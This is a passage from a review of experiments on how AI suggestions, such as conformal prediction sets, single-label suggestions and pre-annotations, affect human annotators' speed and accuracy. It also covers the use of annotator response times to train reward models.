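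In this group, differences in skill seem to have mattered more than differences in caution. But Mizrak and colleagues had already excluded 33 people for finishing implausibly quickly and 15 for repeating the same pattern of answers. People who rush through a survey are usually inaccurate, so leaving them in could have weakened or reversed the correlation. The researchers also ran the study on Google Forms, which by itself records when someone submits a form but not how long each question takes, so the accuracy of the times depends on the timing method they added.

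### Using time to measure the strength of a preference

Developers of language models often ask annotators to choose the better of two AI outputs, then train a "reward model" on many such choices to score new outputs. A single choice shows which output the annotator prefers but not how strongly. Response time might indicate the strength of the preference, because outputs of nearly equal quality are hard to choose between and may take longer to judge.

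The drift-diffusion model makes this precise. Let the drift rate v be the difference in value between the two outputs, and let a be the annotator's decision threshold. Record the choice Y as +1 for the first output and −1 for the second, and call the decision time T. If p is the probability of choosing the first output, the average choice is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. Putting in the model's formula for p gives

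E[Y] = 2 / (1 + exp(−2av)) − 1 = tanh(av)

where E means the average over many repetitions. The model's formula for the average decision time contains the same term:

E[T] = (a/v) · tanh(av)

Dividing the first by the second cancels it:

E[Y] / E[T] = v/a

The average choice divided by the average decision time equals v/a, where v is the strength of the preference and a is the annotator's threshold.

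The next table shows where the time helps, again for a = 1.

| Strength of preference v | Chooses the better output | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% (no better output) | 1.00 s |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.99 s |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 s |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 s |

An annotator's choices can show whether they have a weak preference or none, but response times are almost the same in both cases. Response times are more useful for telling strong preferences apart. An annotator chooses the better output nearly every time whether the preference strength v is 2 or 3, but takes about 30% less time to decide when v is 3.

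This advantage depends on knowing the decision time, not just the total response time. If reading the outputs adds 3 seconds that the analyst doesn't subtract, the ratio is 0.28 for v = 2 and 0.30 for v = 3, and loses most of its information about strength.

Annotators usually see each pair only once, so the analyst can't average its times and has to predict the pair's average time, t. The obvious method chooses the strength r that minimizes the average of (Y − r·t)². If the prediction t is 10% too high, the estimated strength is 9% too low.

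Sawarni and colleagues propose a corrected version, which uses the recorded time T and a rough first estimate r₀ of the strength:

(Y − (T − t)·r₀ − r·t)²

The added term adjusts for the difference between recorded and predicted time. If t and r₀ are both 10% too high, the resulting strength is off by only 0.9%, because the two errors multiply. When a reward model is a weighted sum of features, the error of the choices-only method provably grows exponentially with the strength of the preferences, while the error of the method with the added term grows only polynomially.

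These proofs assume that the drift-diffusion model is right and that everyone shares the same preferences. The experiments don't test either assumption, because Sawarni and colleagues simulated all the choices and response times with that model. For the experiment with Pick-a-Pic, a collection of about 500,000 AI-generated images, they used real images and text prompts but simulated people's choices and response times using the scores of an existing reward model.

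### When annotators differ in caution

If one annotator makes all the choices, an unknown threshold a matters little, because dividing every preference v by the same a leaves their order and relative sizes unchanged. The order can change when annotators have different thresholds. Suppose a cautious annotator with a = 2 judges a pair with v = 1, and a hasty one with a = 1 judges a pair with v = 0.6. The ratios v/a are 0.5 and 0.6, so the weaker preference looks stronger.

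Choices alone have the opposite bias. They depend on a·v, so they exaggerate the preferences of cautious people, who choose more consistently. With enough repeated choices from one annotator, an analyst could multiply the two results, a·v and v/a, to get v², but few data sets contain enough repetitions.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) sorts each annotator's choices from fastest to slowest instead of estimating thresholds. It trains the reward model to reproduce that order, with the largest difference in score for the fastest choice. If an annotator chooses between one pair in 1.2 seconds and another in 2.3 seconds, the model should give the first pair the larger difference. An annotator who takes twice as long over everything produces the same ranking, so constant differences in speed do not affect the training. The method assumes only that faster choices by the same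 person tend to reflect stronger preferences, and does not rely on a drift-diffusion model.

In simulations where some annotators were faster than others, this method performed as well as a choices-only model with 61% to 83% of the data. Ranking everyone's choices together nearly eliminated the advantage. A method that tried to predict the times themselves and ignored differences between annotators did worse than one that used no times.

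With real annotators, however, response time was not a useful signal of preference strength. Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared language-model answers. They ranked choices by response time within each annotator and among texts of similar length. Agreement between annotators was a useful signal. When the researchers ranked comparisons by how many of four annotators agreed, the reward model scored 3.0 percentage points higher on a separate benchmark than a model trained only on the choices. It also matched that model with about 30% fewer comparisons.

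The researchers suggest that the MultiPref times may have included too much besides the choice, since annotators also rated the strength of their preference, judged the answers on several qualities and wrote justifications. A simpler task might give better results. Ranking times within each annotator also can't correct for changes in that person's speed. If an annotator speeds up as much as the students labelling Setswana tweets did, the later choices will look like stronger preferences unless the analyst also ranks each session separately.

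Measuring agreement requires more than one annotation per item, whereas software can record a response time with the first. MultiPref, for example, used four annotations of every comparison to measure agreement.

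## Whether prediction sets make people faster on average

Most of the evidence on response time so far comes from people who labelled items without help. In a 2024 trial, Cresswell and colleagues timed people with and without prediction sets and found a clear gain in speed on only one of three tasks. In a larger experiment with much longer lists, people who saw sets were slightly slower than people who saw none.

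### How the 2024 trial worked

The trial compared three groups. The control group saw each item and the full list of labels. A second group also saw a top-3 set, and a third saw a conformal set. Everyone could pick any label from the list. The two groups with sets saw the same coverage figure, but not the model's ranking of the labels or its probability for each one.

Cresswell and colleagues recruited 450 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. They randomly assigned each person to one task and one group, with 50 people in each of the nine combinations. Each task is named after the dataset that supplied its items.

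| | ObjectNet | GoEmotions | Few-NERD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | Photograph of a household object, shown for 0.22 s | Reddit comment | Name highlighted in a Wikipedia sentence |
| Labels to choose from | 20 objects | 10 emotions | 20 types of entity |
| Timed trials per person | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Model's top guess correct | 83.3% | 67.2% | 91.1% |
| Coverage of top-3 sets | 95.0% | 94.4% | 98.3% |
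| Coverage of conformal sets | 94.1% | 91.8% | 98.2% |
| Average size of conformal sets | 1.68 | 2.49 | 1.82 |

The trial almost certainly used 20 labels for Few-NERD. Its main text gives ten, but the appendix lists 20 by name and attributes ten labels only to the emotion task. The number matters because a shortlist can save more searching when the full list is longer.

Participants saw labelled examples of every class and did 20 practice trials before the timed ones. The emotion task was easy to rush through without trying, so the researchers added two attention checks to it and replaced the one person who failed both.

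Participants saw the correct answer after every response, so they could learn how often the sets omitted it. At the coverage in the table, a conformal set would omit the correct answer in about one of 50 Few-NERD trials, four of 50 emotion trials and six of 100 photograph trials.

### Results for accuracy and speed

The conformal group was the most accurate on all three tasks. Cresswell and colleagues report the differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individuals within the groups. The conformal group's advantage over the control group was 0.8 for photographs and 1.0 for both emotions and entities. Its advantage over the top-3 group was 0.5 for photographs, 0.4 for emotions and 0.7 for entities. The 0.4 for emotions corresponds to 59.1% correct answers with conformal sets and 55.4% with top-3 sets.

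The researchers added up each person's response times over all the timed trials, so that each person counted once, and then compared the group averages in pairs. The table gives the size of the gap between each pair and its p-value, which is the probability of seeing a gap at least that large if the groups did not really differ.

| Response times compared | ObjectNet | GoEmotions | Few-NERD |
|---|---|---|---|
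| Top-3 sets and control | p = 0.6, d = 0.1 | p = 0.1, d = 0.3 | p = 0.3, d = 0.2 |
| Conformal sets and control | p = 0.07, d = 0.4 | p = 0.3, d = 0.2 | p = 0.00006, d = 0.9 |
| Conformal sets and top-3 sets | p = 0.2, d = 0.2 | p = 0.5, d = 0.1 | p = 0.00004, d = 0.9 |

On Few-NERD, the conformal group was much faster than both other groups. If the times in each group followed a bell curve with the same spread, a random person from the conformal group would be faster than a random person from the control group about three times in four. Both comparisons use the same 50 conformal participants, so they aren't independent, and if those people happened to be quick, both gaps would be too large. But the p-values are far too small for that to be likely, even after allowing for nine comparisons.

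The conformal group also had the lowest average time on the photographs, but chance could more easily explain that gap. On the emotion task, the control group was fastest, but none of the gaps was statistically significant, so the evidence that sets slowed people down is weak. With 50 people per group, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction.

On Few-NERD, the conformal group was also more accurate than the other two groups, so its gain in speed did not come from hurrying. The sets must have given people better evidence or saved them some work. On the emotion task, sets improved accuracy without clearly slowing people down, which many developers would consider a good result even without a gain in speed.

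On Few-NERD, adoption rates were 99% in both the top-3 and the conformal group, yet one group was much faster than the other, so adoption rates alone would not have shown the difference in speed.

### Reading cost and narrowing benefit

Cresswell and colleagues attribute the mixed results to two opposing effects they had considered before the trial. A prediction set narrows the choice, but reading and weighing the options in it can take more time than the narrowing saves.

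A simple formula shows how the balance could tip either way:

change in response time = k·r − q·S

Here k is the number of labels in the set, r is the time to read and weigh each one, S is the time needed to search the full list, and q is the share of items on which the person uses the set to skip that search. Suppose, with invented numbers, that r is 0.4 seconds, q is one half, and searching takes 2 seconds for 20 labels and 1 second for ten. The trial's average set sizes would then give these results:

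| Change from control | ObjectNet | GoEmotions | Few-NERD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-3 sets | 0.2 s slower | 0.7 s slower | 0.2 s slower |
| Conformal sets | 0.3 s faster | 0.5 s slower | 0.3 s faster |

As in the trial, the formula puts the conformal group fastest on the two tasks with 20 labels and the control group fastest on the emotion task. But numbers that fit are easy to find, and other values of r and q would reverse some of these results. The formula also predicts about the same time saving for photographs as for entities, whereas the trial found a clear gain only for entities.

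One possible reason is that a set can let people skip reading the item as well as the list. A Few-NERD participant who saw a single suggested label, and had learned that the sets were almost never wrong, could press its key without reading the sentence. Participants could not save time this way with the photographs, which disappeared after 0.22 seconds regardless. A top-3 set would not allow this shortcut either, because a person still has to read the sentence to choose among three labels. That would explain why the top-3 sets brought no clear gain in speed on Few-NERD, although their coverage was just as high.

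If this is what happened, part of the gain in speed came from people relying on the AI without checking it, rather than from having fewer options to consider. The average times fit either explanation, and people may have done some of both.

The trial tested the total effect of showing a set by comparison with a control group. It also compared conformal sets with top-3 sets from the same model that had nearly the same coverage. The conformal sets were shorter on average, and their length indicated the model's confidence. Either difference could have made people faster on Few-NERD, and the trial had no group that would separate the two effects, such as one that saw sets whose length varied independently of the model's confidence.

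The study did not separately measure the time or effort spent reading the prediction sets. It recorded a single time for each answer, did not track where participants looked, and did not ask how much effort the task took. The mixed results are also a weak test of the explanation, because it allows for both faster and slower answers and so fits almost any pattern of average times.

In a follow-up within the trial, another 50 people did the emotion task with conformal sets from the same model and with the same target coverage, but averaging 2.77 labels instead of 2.49. Their accuracy was 56.9%, about two percentage points lower than with the shorter sets. Cresswell and colleagues report only accuracy for this comparison, not response time. Response times might not have been very informative anyway, since at 0.4 seconds per label the longer sets would add only about 0.1 seconds to each answer.

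A better test would highlight the suggested labels in the full list instead of repeating them on a separate line. People would get the same shortlist with almost nothing extra to read. If they were faster than people who saw the separate line, the difference would be a direct estimate of the time spent reading that line.

Some evidence from another kind of task suggests that extra options take time. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) compares interfaces for collecting people's opinions of different options. Interfaces that listed several options at once made each decision take longer but did not increase the time per option. Each extra option therefore seems to add to the total time, as the formula assumes. Annotators might be less affected, because they can stop reading a set as soon as they find a label that fits.

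### A larger experiment with longer lists

The conformal sets in the 2024 trial averaged about two labels. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, gave people far more to read. Their 599 participants each labelled 16 photographs, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. Participants were split into four groups of about 150, which saw either no predictions, the model's top prediction, its top ten, or a conformal set with a 95% coverage target.

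The model was trained on ordinary photographs, and 12 of the 16 images were distorted with blur, snow or frost to make them unlike its training data. The model was less certain about many of these, so the conformal sets were larger. Average set size ranged from 2.6 labels for the easiest category of images to 91 for the hardest, and was about 34 when weighted by how often participants saw each category. Jessica Hullman, whose lab ran the experiment, writes in a blog post that some sets had more than 100 labels.

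Participants took about 20 minutes on average. Those who saw ten predictions or a conformal set took slightly longer than those who saw one prediction or none. Zhang and colleagues mention this difference only in passing and did not test whether it could be due to chance. Their planned analysis covered accuracy, how far wrong answers were from the right one, and how much participants would pay for the predictions.

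The times are also much coarser than those in Cresswell and colleagues' trial. In the text, the 20 minutes is the time spent on the 16 images, but in the accompanying chart it is the study completion time, which would include instructions, practice and the questions at the end. The groups that saw predictions also had to watch instructional videos on how to explore them. Some of the extra minutes may therefore not have been spent labelling, although the group with a single prediction also had these videos and was not noticeably slow.

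A shortlist of 34 labels saved no time over the full list of 1,000, but participants didn't have to read the full list. They could type the first few letters of a word and pick from the matching labels, so someone who recognised a minivan could find its label quickly without the model's help. Search time depends on how people search as well as on the number of labels, so a prediction set saves less time when people have a good search box.

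Participants could also hover over any suggested label to see an example photograph, or click on it to browse related labels. This probably helped some of them find the right answer, but a group shown dozens of suggestions had many more opportunities to spend time this way than a group shown one.

The predictions made people more accurate. Participants without them labelled 41% of the images correctly, compared with 63% for those with one prediction, 64% with ten and 66% with conformal sets. Most of the gain in accuracy came from the first prediction, and people who saw only one took less time than those who saw a longer list.

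That average combines very different results for different images. On hard, distorted photographs with sets averaging 30 labels, people were right 45% of the time with conformal sets and 17% of the time with a single prediction, which was always wrong for those images. On the hardest photographs, with sets averaging 91 labels, people were right 51% of the time with conformal sets and 52% with no predictions. Lists that long seem not to have helped, and Zhang and colleagues suggest it might be better to show no predictions for such images.

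People can also miss the right answer in a long list. When participants with conformal sets mislabelled an undistorted photograph, the correct label was in the set 60% of the time. Zhang and colleagues suspect that long sets increase mental effort and lead people to settle for a label that seems good enough, but they did not measure effort. Someone who settles early would also finish sooner, which would partly offset the time spent reading the set.

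Participants' descriptions of their strategies suggest that narrowing the choice is only part of how people use a set. In the conformal group, about 39% said they looked at the predictions first and then judged whether they were right. Another 23% said they formed their own idea first and then checked it against the predictions. These participants read the set too late for it to narrow their choice, so reading it was mostly an extra step. Checking may still catch mistakes, which would raise accuracy but take more time. About 10% consulted the predictions only when they could not recognise the image, so they avoided most of the reading.

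The two experiments differ too much for their results to be combined into one average effect. Cresswell and colleagues' sessions lasted about 19 minutes, judging by participants' pay, and included about 90 trials, counting practice. That is roughly 13 seconds per trial, even including instructions and feedback. Zhang and colleagues' participants spent up to 75 seconds per image. If a shortlist saved a few seconds, that would be a large gain in the first experiment but hard to notice in the second.

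### Studies since 2024

No trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have timed people using prediction sets. The closest successor to the 2024 trial, *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), had almost the same design and another 600 participants. It examined whether sets help equally with photographs, biographies and recordings of different groups of people, and reports accuracy but not response times.

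One of its tasks would suit a study of how much time reading a prediction set adds. Participants listened to an actor speak a short phrase and chose the emotion expressed. The set appeared only when the recording ended, after about four seconds, and participants could not answer before then. Response time measured from that moment would include reading the set but not the first hearing of the recording. Researchers could time a control group from the same moment.

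In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people play a game about fighting wildfires. Players with AI help had to choose from a smaller set of actions selected by the AI. They did about 30% better than people playing alone and slightly better than the AI. The main results concern how well people played, not how fast.

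For labelling, a compulsory set would replace the full list of labels instead of adding to it. Annotators would have fewer labels to read, so the case for a gain in speed is stronger than in either of the 2024 experiments. But they couldn't choose the right label when the set omitted it, so with 92% coverage at least 8% of their answers would be wrong.

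## What changes when the AI suggests a single label

A prediction set with one label gives the annotator almost nothing to read and nothing to choose between, so if sets save time at all, they should do so on these items. Cresswell and colleagues sorted the answers in their 2024 trial by the size of each item's conformal set. In all three tasks, all three groups took longer on items with larger sets, including the control group, which never saw a set. Conformal sets saved the most time on items with only one label in the set.

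Accuracy followed the same pattern. Control participants made more mistakes on items with larger conformal sets, so the items people found hard tended to be the ones the model was uncertain about. Conformal sets raised accuracy most when they contained a single label.

Cresswell and colleagues had not planned these exploratory analyses before the trial and did not test any of the differences for significance. They present the results as bar charts without exact values, so the direction of each difference is clearer than its size. The bars for the largest sets are probably also noisy, because such sets were rare. The sets for photographs averaged 1.68 labels, so at most 17% of them could have contained five.

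### Separating easy items from helpful suggestions

Comparing singletons with larger sets within the conformal group would overstate how much time a single suggestion saves, because singleton items are easier anyway. The control group's times reveal how much easier. Suppose the average response times were as follows (all invented):

| | Singleton items | Other items | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
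| Control group | 5.0 s | 8.0 s | 3.0 s |
| Conformal group | 3.5 s | 8.2 s | 4.7 s |
| Effect of showing the set | 1.5 s faster | 0.2 s slower | 1.7 s |

The conformal group was 4.7 seconds faster on singleton items, where the AI suggests only one label, than on the rest. The control group, which saw no suggestions, was 3.0 seconds faster on the same items, so 3.0 of the 4.7 seconds come from the items being easier. The other 1.7 seconds come from the display, which made responses 1.5 seconds faster on singletons and 0.2 seconds slower on longer sets.

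With log-transformed times, difficulty would account for 55% of the gap instead of 64%, because a saving of 1.5 seconds is a larger proportion of a short response than of a long one.

The average saving depends on the share of items that get a singleton. If 60% do, it is 0.6 × 1.5 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.82 seconds per item. If only 20% do, it falls to 0.14 seconds, and below about 12% the sets slow people down on average. Average effects could therefore differ widely between two trials even if people responded to singletons in the same way.

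The share of singletons also affected accuracy in the emotion task. When Cresswell and colleagues gave new participants longer sets from the same model, accuracy for sets of any given size stayed about the same, but overall accuracy fell because fewer sets were singletons. The share of singletons probably doesn't explain all the differences in speed between tasks, though. The photograph sets were shorter on average than the named-entity sets, but only the entity task had a clear gain in speed.

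A developer also can't assume that every additional singleton would save 1.5 seconds. Lowering the coverage target would turn some two-label sets into singletons, but the items with those sets are harder than the ones that already had singletons, and their single labels would be wrong more often.

### Why the groups are comparable

Comparing the two groups on singleton items is fair because set size depends only on the model and the item. A photograph's set is the same size whether or not the participant sees the set, so a researcher can sort the control group's answers by set size too.

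Sorting by what participants do would be riskier. If an analyst compared the control group with only those participants in the conformal group who accepted the single label, the comparison would leave out people who doubted the suggestion and spent time on an alternative. The suggestion would then seem to save more time than it did.

Each participant in the trial saw a random sample of items, so the groups match only on average. In the entity task, each group gave 2,500 answers about a pool of 2,000 sentences, an average of 1.25 per sentence. That is far too few to compare times on any one sentence, but enough to compare averages over hundreds of singleton items.

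Set size also depends partly on chance. Leaving out the penalty for long sets, the RAPS score that Cresswell and colleagues used for each label is

total probability of the likelier labels + u × the label's own probability

where u is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose the cutoff is 0.90 and the model gives "candle" a probability of 0.85 and "flashlight" 0.10. The set always includes "candle", because its score is at most 0.85. The score for "flashlight" is 0.85 + 0.10u, which is within the cutoff only if u is 0.5 or less. The photograph therefore has an even chance of getting a singleton or a set of two.

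This randomness does not bias the comparison, since participants can't influence it either. It could even be useful, because among photographs like this one, chance alone decides whether the set has one label or two. The two groups should therefore be equally hard on average, so any difference in response time between them would come from the display. Cresswell and colleagues did not report this comparison, which would require many items close to the cutoff.

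### How people might use a single label

Faster answers on singletons don't show what people did with the suggestion. Hullman and colleagues model several ways of using a prediction set. The models describe beliefs and choices, not response time, but each has implications for how long a person would take on a singleton.

In one model, people consider only the labels in the suggested set and treat them as equally likely, so they treat a single label as certain and have nothing left to decide. Their response time is then just the time it takes to read the label and press its key, which should be about the same for easy and hard items. A very cautious person who prepares for the worst case within the set would behave the same way, because a single label leaves only one case to consider.

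In another model, people treat the set as evidence and combine it with what they already believed. They divide the stated coverage among the labels in the set, in proportion to how likely each label seemed beforehand. If the set contains a single label, that label receives all of the coverage, so with a stated coverage of 95%, a label that seemed to have a one-in-six chance rises to 95%. This treats coverage as the chance that a particular set contains the correct label, which conformal prediction does not guarantee, but people may well reason this way.

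The drift-diffusion model gives a rough estimate of the time this could save. Suppose a person choosing between two labels has no initial preference and wants to be 98% sure before answering. In the running total of evidence described earlier, 98% certainty corresponds to ln(0.98/0.02), or 3.9. A suggestion that the person believes with 95% certainty adds 2.9, about three-quarters of the evidence needed. If the item supports the suggestion, a brief look is enough. If the item contradicts it, the person needs 2.9 of opposing evidence to cancel the suggestion and another 3.9 to reach 98% certainty, a total of 6.8, which should take much longer to collect than deciding without help.

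In the entity task, the stated coverage was 98%, so this person could have answered without reading the sentence. In the emotion task, it was 92%, which gives log-odds of only 2.4. This difference might help explain why sets saved more time in the entity task, although the tasks differed in many other ways.

People who decide first and then check the single suggested label take as long as they would have alone, plus the time to read the label. People who ignore the suggestion take as long as the control group.

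The time saved in the 2024 trial suggests that at least some people used the singletons to shorten their decisions, but how many did so can't be determined from an average. In the invented example, the conformal group averaged 3.5 seconds on singleton items. Everyone might have taken about 3.5 seconds, or half might have accepted the label in 2 seconds while the other half ignored it and took 5.

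### Justified trust or an unchecked answer

When the AI suggests a single label, a fast answer might come from someone who glanced at the item and saw that the label fitted, or from someone who accepted it without looking at the item. If the label is right, both people give the same answer, and they may take about the same time.

In *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025) simulate two kinds of annotator who also become indistinguishable when the set contains a single label. One is an expert who always picks the right label if the set contains it. The other picks a label from the set at random, so if a three-label set contains the right label, this annotator has a one-in-three chance of picking it. With a single label, both are right exactly when that label is right. Neither ever chooses a label outside the set, though a real annotator can.

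To find out whether people check singletons, a researcher therefore has to look at the wrong ones. The strategies described above predict different behaviour there:

| Use of the set | Single label is right | Single label is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Choose only from the set | Fast, however hard the item is | Equally fast, and always mistaken |
| Treat the set as evidence | Faster than the control group | A quick mistake or a slow correction |
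| Decide first, then check the set | Slightly slower than the control group | Slower if the mismatch prompts a second look |
| Ignore the set | Same as the control group | Same as the control group |

Accuracy on wrong singletons should be compared with the control group's accuracy on the same items, because people may also mislabel items that a confident model gets wrong. If the control group labels 70% of these items correctly and the conformal group 40%, the suggestions reduced accuracy by 30 percentage points. If both groups label 40% correctly, the suggestions caused no net loss of accuracy, even though most of the conformal group's answers were wrong.

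Response times can also help show whether people check the label against the item. People who never look at the item can't tell when a label is wrong, so they should be equally fast on right and wrong singletons. People who check should slow down when the label doesn't match the item. If the control group took 1 second longer on items with wrong singletons and the conformal group took 3 seconds longer, the extra 2 seconds would be good evidence that at least some people were checking.

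The difficulty is that wrong singletons are rare. In the entity task, the sets missed the right label in 1.8% of cases, or about 45 of the conformal group's 2,500 trials, and some of those sets had more than one label. Zhang and colleagues measured this more directly. Their method gave 13,967 of 25,000 ordinary photographs a set with one label or none, and 3.9% of those sets missed the right label. At that rate, a participant who sees 30 singletons will see about one that is wrong.

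Deliberately showing a participant five more wrong singletons would raise the error rate that participant sees from about 3% to 17%. If participants see the correct answer after every item, as they did in the 2024 trial, they would soon learn to distrust the suggestions. The coverage figure on the screen would also be false. A better design would recruit more people and show each only one or two wrong singletons. With 300 participants, even one each would provide 300 informative trials.

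Cresswell and colleagues do not report separate results for sets containing a single, wrong label, but a smaller experiment within their trial gives indirect evidence. They repeated the photograph task with a weaker model, whose top guess was right only 61.1% of the time and whose sets contained the right label for about 80% of photographs. Their chart shows that participants were still right at least 85% of the time. At least 5 in every 100 answers must therefore have been correct labels from outside the set, so participants did not simply accept whatever the model suggested.

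This does not show that people also checked the suggestions in the entity task, where skipping the sentence could save far more time than skipping a brief look at a photograph.

Skipping the check can also be reasonable. If 4% of singletons are wrong and each check takes 2 seconds, catching each mistake takes at least 50 seconds, or about 11 pence at the trial's average pay of £7.80 an hour. On the emotion and entity tasks, the model's top guess was right more often than the participants were, even when they had its help, so someone who accepted every singleton without looking might have scored well.

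For the developer, however, an answer given without checking the suggestion adds nothing to the model's prediction. If the model's singletons are accurate enough to use without checking, software can accept them automatically. In the invented example, that would save the 5.0 seconds an unaided person spends on a singleton item, instead of the 1.5 seconds that the suggestion saves. If the developer needs an independent check, a fast answer that merely repeats the suggestion fails to provide one, even when the label is right.

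Mistakes can also concentrate on particular labels. Ding and colleagues built conformal sets for photographs of 1,081 plant species, many of them rare. The sets had a coverage target of 90% and averaged only 1.57 labels, but for 421 species they omitted the right answer at least half the time. Annotators who accept such suggestions would mislabel many of the rare plants. Ding and colleagues warn that retraining the model on those labels may make it even worse at recognising rare species.

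### Unequal benefits for different groups

*Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, which followed the 2024 trial, found that the benefit of sets can also depend on whom the items depict. In one task, participants named the occupation of a person in a photograph. The model was less accurate on photographs of older people than on those of younger people. Cresswell and colleagues compared ordinary conformal sets with sets designed to have the same coverage for every age group. Equalising coverage made the sets longer for the groups on which the model was less accurate, and the largest difference in average set size between age groups rose from 0.75 labels to 3.16.

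The researchers used the size of an item's ordinary conformal set as a measure of its difficulty. Their regression estimated the odds of a correct answer from this size, the kind of help the participant had, and the item's group. They included the size for every participant, even those who saw no sets or a different kind of set, so it describes the item rather than what the participant saw, as in the comparison of response times above.

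With equal-coverage sets, the odds of a correct answer were 37% higher than in the control group for photographs of younger people and 9% lower for photographs of older people. If people without help were right 80% of the time on both (an invented figure), these sets would raise their accuracy to about 85% for younger people and lower it to about 78% for older people. The fall could easily be due to chance, because the data set contained few photographs of older people. But in all three tasks, the gap between the groups that benefited most and least was larger with equal-coverage sets than with ordinary ones.

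| Largest benefit divided by smallest (odds ratios) | Ordinary conformal sets | Equal-coverage sets |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, by age | 1.26 | 1.51 |
| Biographies, by gender | 1.12 | 1.33 |
| Voice recordings, by gender | 1.01 | 1.28 |

A value of 1 would mean that every group benefited equally. For voice recordings, ordinary sets came very close to 1, even though their coverage differed by 3.9 percentage points between men and women. Their average size was almost the same for men and women.

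Cresswell and colleagues then compared the groups and found that accuracy gains varied with set size and the frequency of singletons, but not with coverage or adoption rate. This analysis had only nine data points, from three tasks with three kinds of set each. Groups with more singletons tend to have smaller sets overall, so the analysis can't separate the effect of singletons from that of set size.

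If singletons save the most time, as the 2024 trial suggests, groups that see more of them would also save more time. With the invented times used earlier, a group with 60% singletons would save 0.82 seconds per item, and one with 20% would save 0.14.

Cresswell and colleagues suggest that developers try to equalise set size or singleton frequency, rather than coverage, across groups. But if the model is less accurate on a group, more singletons for that group would also mean more wrong ones. Whether the group benefits would depend on how often annotators notice the mistakes.

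## Time savings from pre-filled labels and language-model suggestions

An annotator who sees a prediction set still has to enter an answer. With a pre-annotation, a model has already entered one, and the annotator checks it, then accepts, edits or deletes it. Some recent experiments found that pre-annotations reduced annotation time by a quarter or more, and others found no time savings.

### When checking is quicker than producing

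The time saved on an item is roughly

time saved = (D − C) + (1 − r)·M

D is the time an unaided annotator needs to decide on an answer, and C is the time it takes to read the suggestion and check it against the item. M is the manual work of entering an answer from scratch, such as drawing an outline, and r is the share of that work left to do.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that deciding takes 10 seconds and checking takes 12, because the annotator has to read a suggestion as well as the item. If drawing an outline takes 30 seconds and the suggested outline leaves 40% of that work, the annotator saves 16 seconds out of 40. If the manual work is ticking a box, which takes 2 seconds, and the suggestion leaves 20% of it, the annotator loses 0.4 seconds. The fraction of manual work left, r, can exceed 1, because deleting a bad outline and starting again takes more manual work than starting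 with a blank image.

When entering an answer takes only a click or two, a large time saving has to come from a shorter decision. C must then be well below D, which usually means that the annotator is relying partly on the suggestion to decide.

### Studies that found a saving

Video labelling involves a lot of manual work that model suggestions could replace. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, 2026), 18 volunteers divided surveillance-style videos into events, named each event and marked it as normal or abnormal. Each person labelled five videos from scratch and five that a model had already segmented and labelled. The order varied between people, and nobody saw the same video twice.

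With suggested segments, the average time from loading a video to submitting the labels fell from 190 to 146 seconds. The estimated reduction was 23.1% (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 32.8%) in an analysis of log times that allowed for differences between annotators and between videos. Thirteen of the 18 annotators were faster. They still edited most of the suggested segments, moving the boundaries of 65%, relabelling half and leaving only 24% unchanged. Some said the suggestions mainly saved them from working out an initial division of the video.

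*AnnoABSA* (Hellwig, Fehle and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool for labelling opinions in reviews. Each opinion needs a four-part label. For "The pizza was delicious", the annotator marks "pizza" and "delicious" in the text, then picks a category and a sentiment from menus. A language model can suggest complete labels, using as examples the most similar sentences the annotator has already labelled.

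In a study by Hellwig and colleagues, eight students experienced in this kind of work labelled 50 restaurant-review sentences with suggestions and 50 without, on separate days and in varying order. The average time per sentence fell from 34.8 seconds without suggestions to 24.2 seconds with them, or by 30.5% (t(7) = −3.64, p = 0.008). The size of the saving is uncertain because only eight people took part, and the test result implies a 95% confidence interval from 3.7 to 17.5 seconds. The researchers did not report whether the faster labels were as accurate.

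The largest savings are in outlining regions in images. *Speeding up the annotation process in semantic segmentation industrial applications* (2026) reports that pre-annotations cut the median time per image by 73% to 84%, depending on the type of image. Annotating the whole data set from scratch would have taken about 162 hours, compared with 37 hours using pre-annotations.

### Studies that found little or no saving

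Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, predicted that language-model suggestions would make annotators faster, but the prediction failed. They recruited 410 crowdworkers to read excerpts from community conversations and tick the themes that applied. In the main experiment, the excerpts came from conversations among people in New York about COVID-19 and vaccines, and annotators chose from 20 themes, such as "Family & Friends" as an influence on health decisions. Each annotator worked under only one condition.

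| Suggestions shown | Average time per excerpt |
|---|---|
| None | 54.3 s |
| GPT-4's labels, highlighted in the list of themes | 66.2 s |
| GPT-4's labels, as a line of text | 78.0 s |
| The same line, identified as coming from AI | 78.8 s |
| Llama's labels, as a line of text | 91.1 s |

On a second set of conversations, from Boston, annotators took 72.2 seconds without suggestions and 84.4 with them.

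These times overstate how much the suggestions slowed annotators, because assisted annotators also had to rate how helpful and accurate the suggestions were for every excerpt. To account for the whole slowdown, that rating would have to take about 12 seconds with highlighted labels and 24 with GPT-4's line of text. It could conceivably take 12 seconds if an annotator reread the suggestions first. But all the assisted groups answered the same question, so the rating doesn't obviously explain why highlighting was 12 seconds faster than text. That difference more likely arose because annotators who saw a line of text had to find each suggested theme in the list themselves. If the rating took 12 seconds, the suggestions themselves would have added no time when highlighted and 12 seconds when shown as text.

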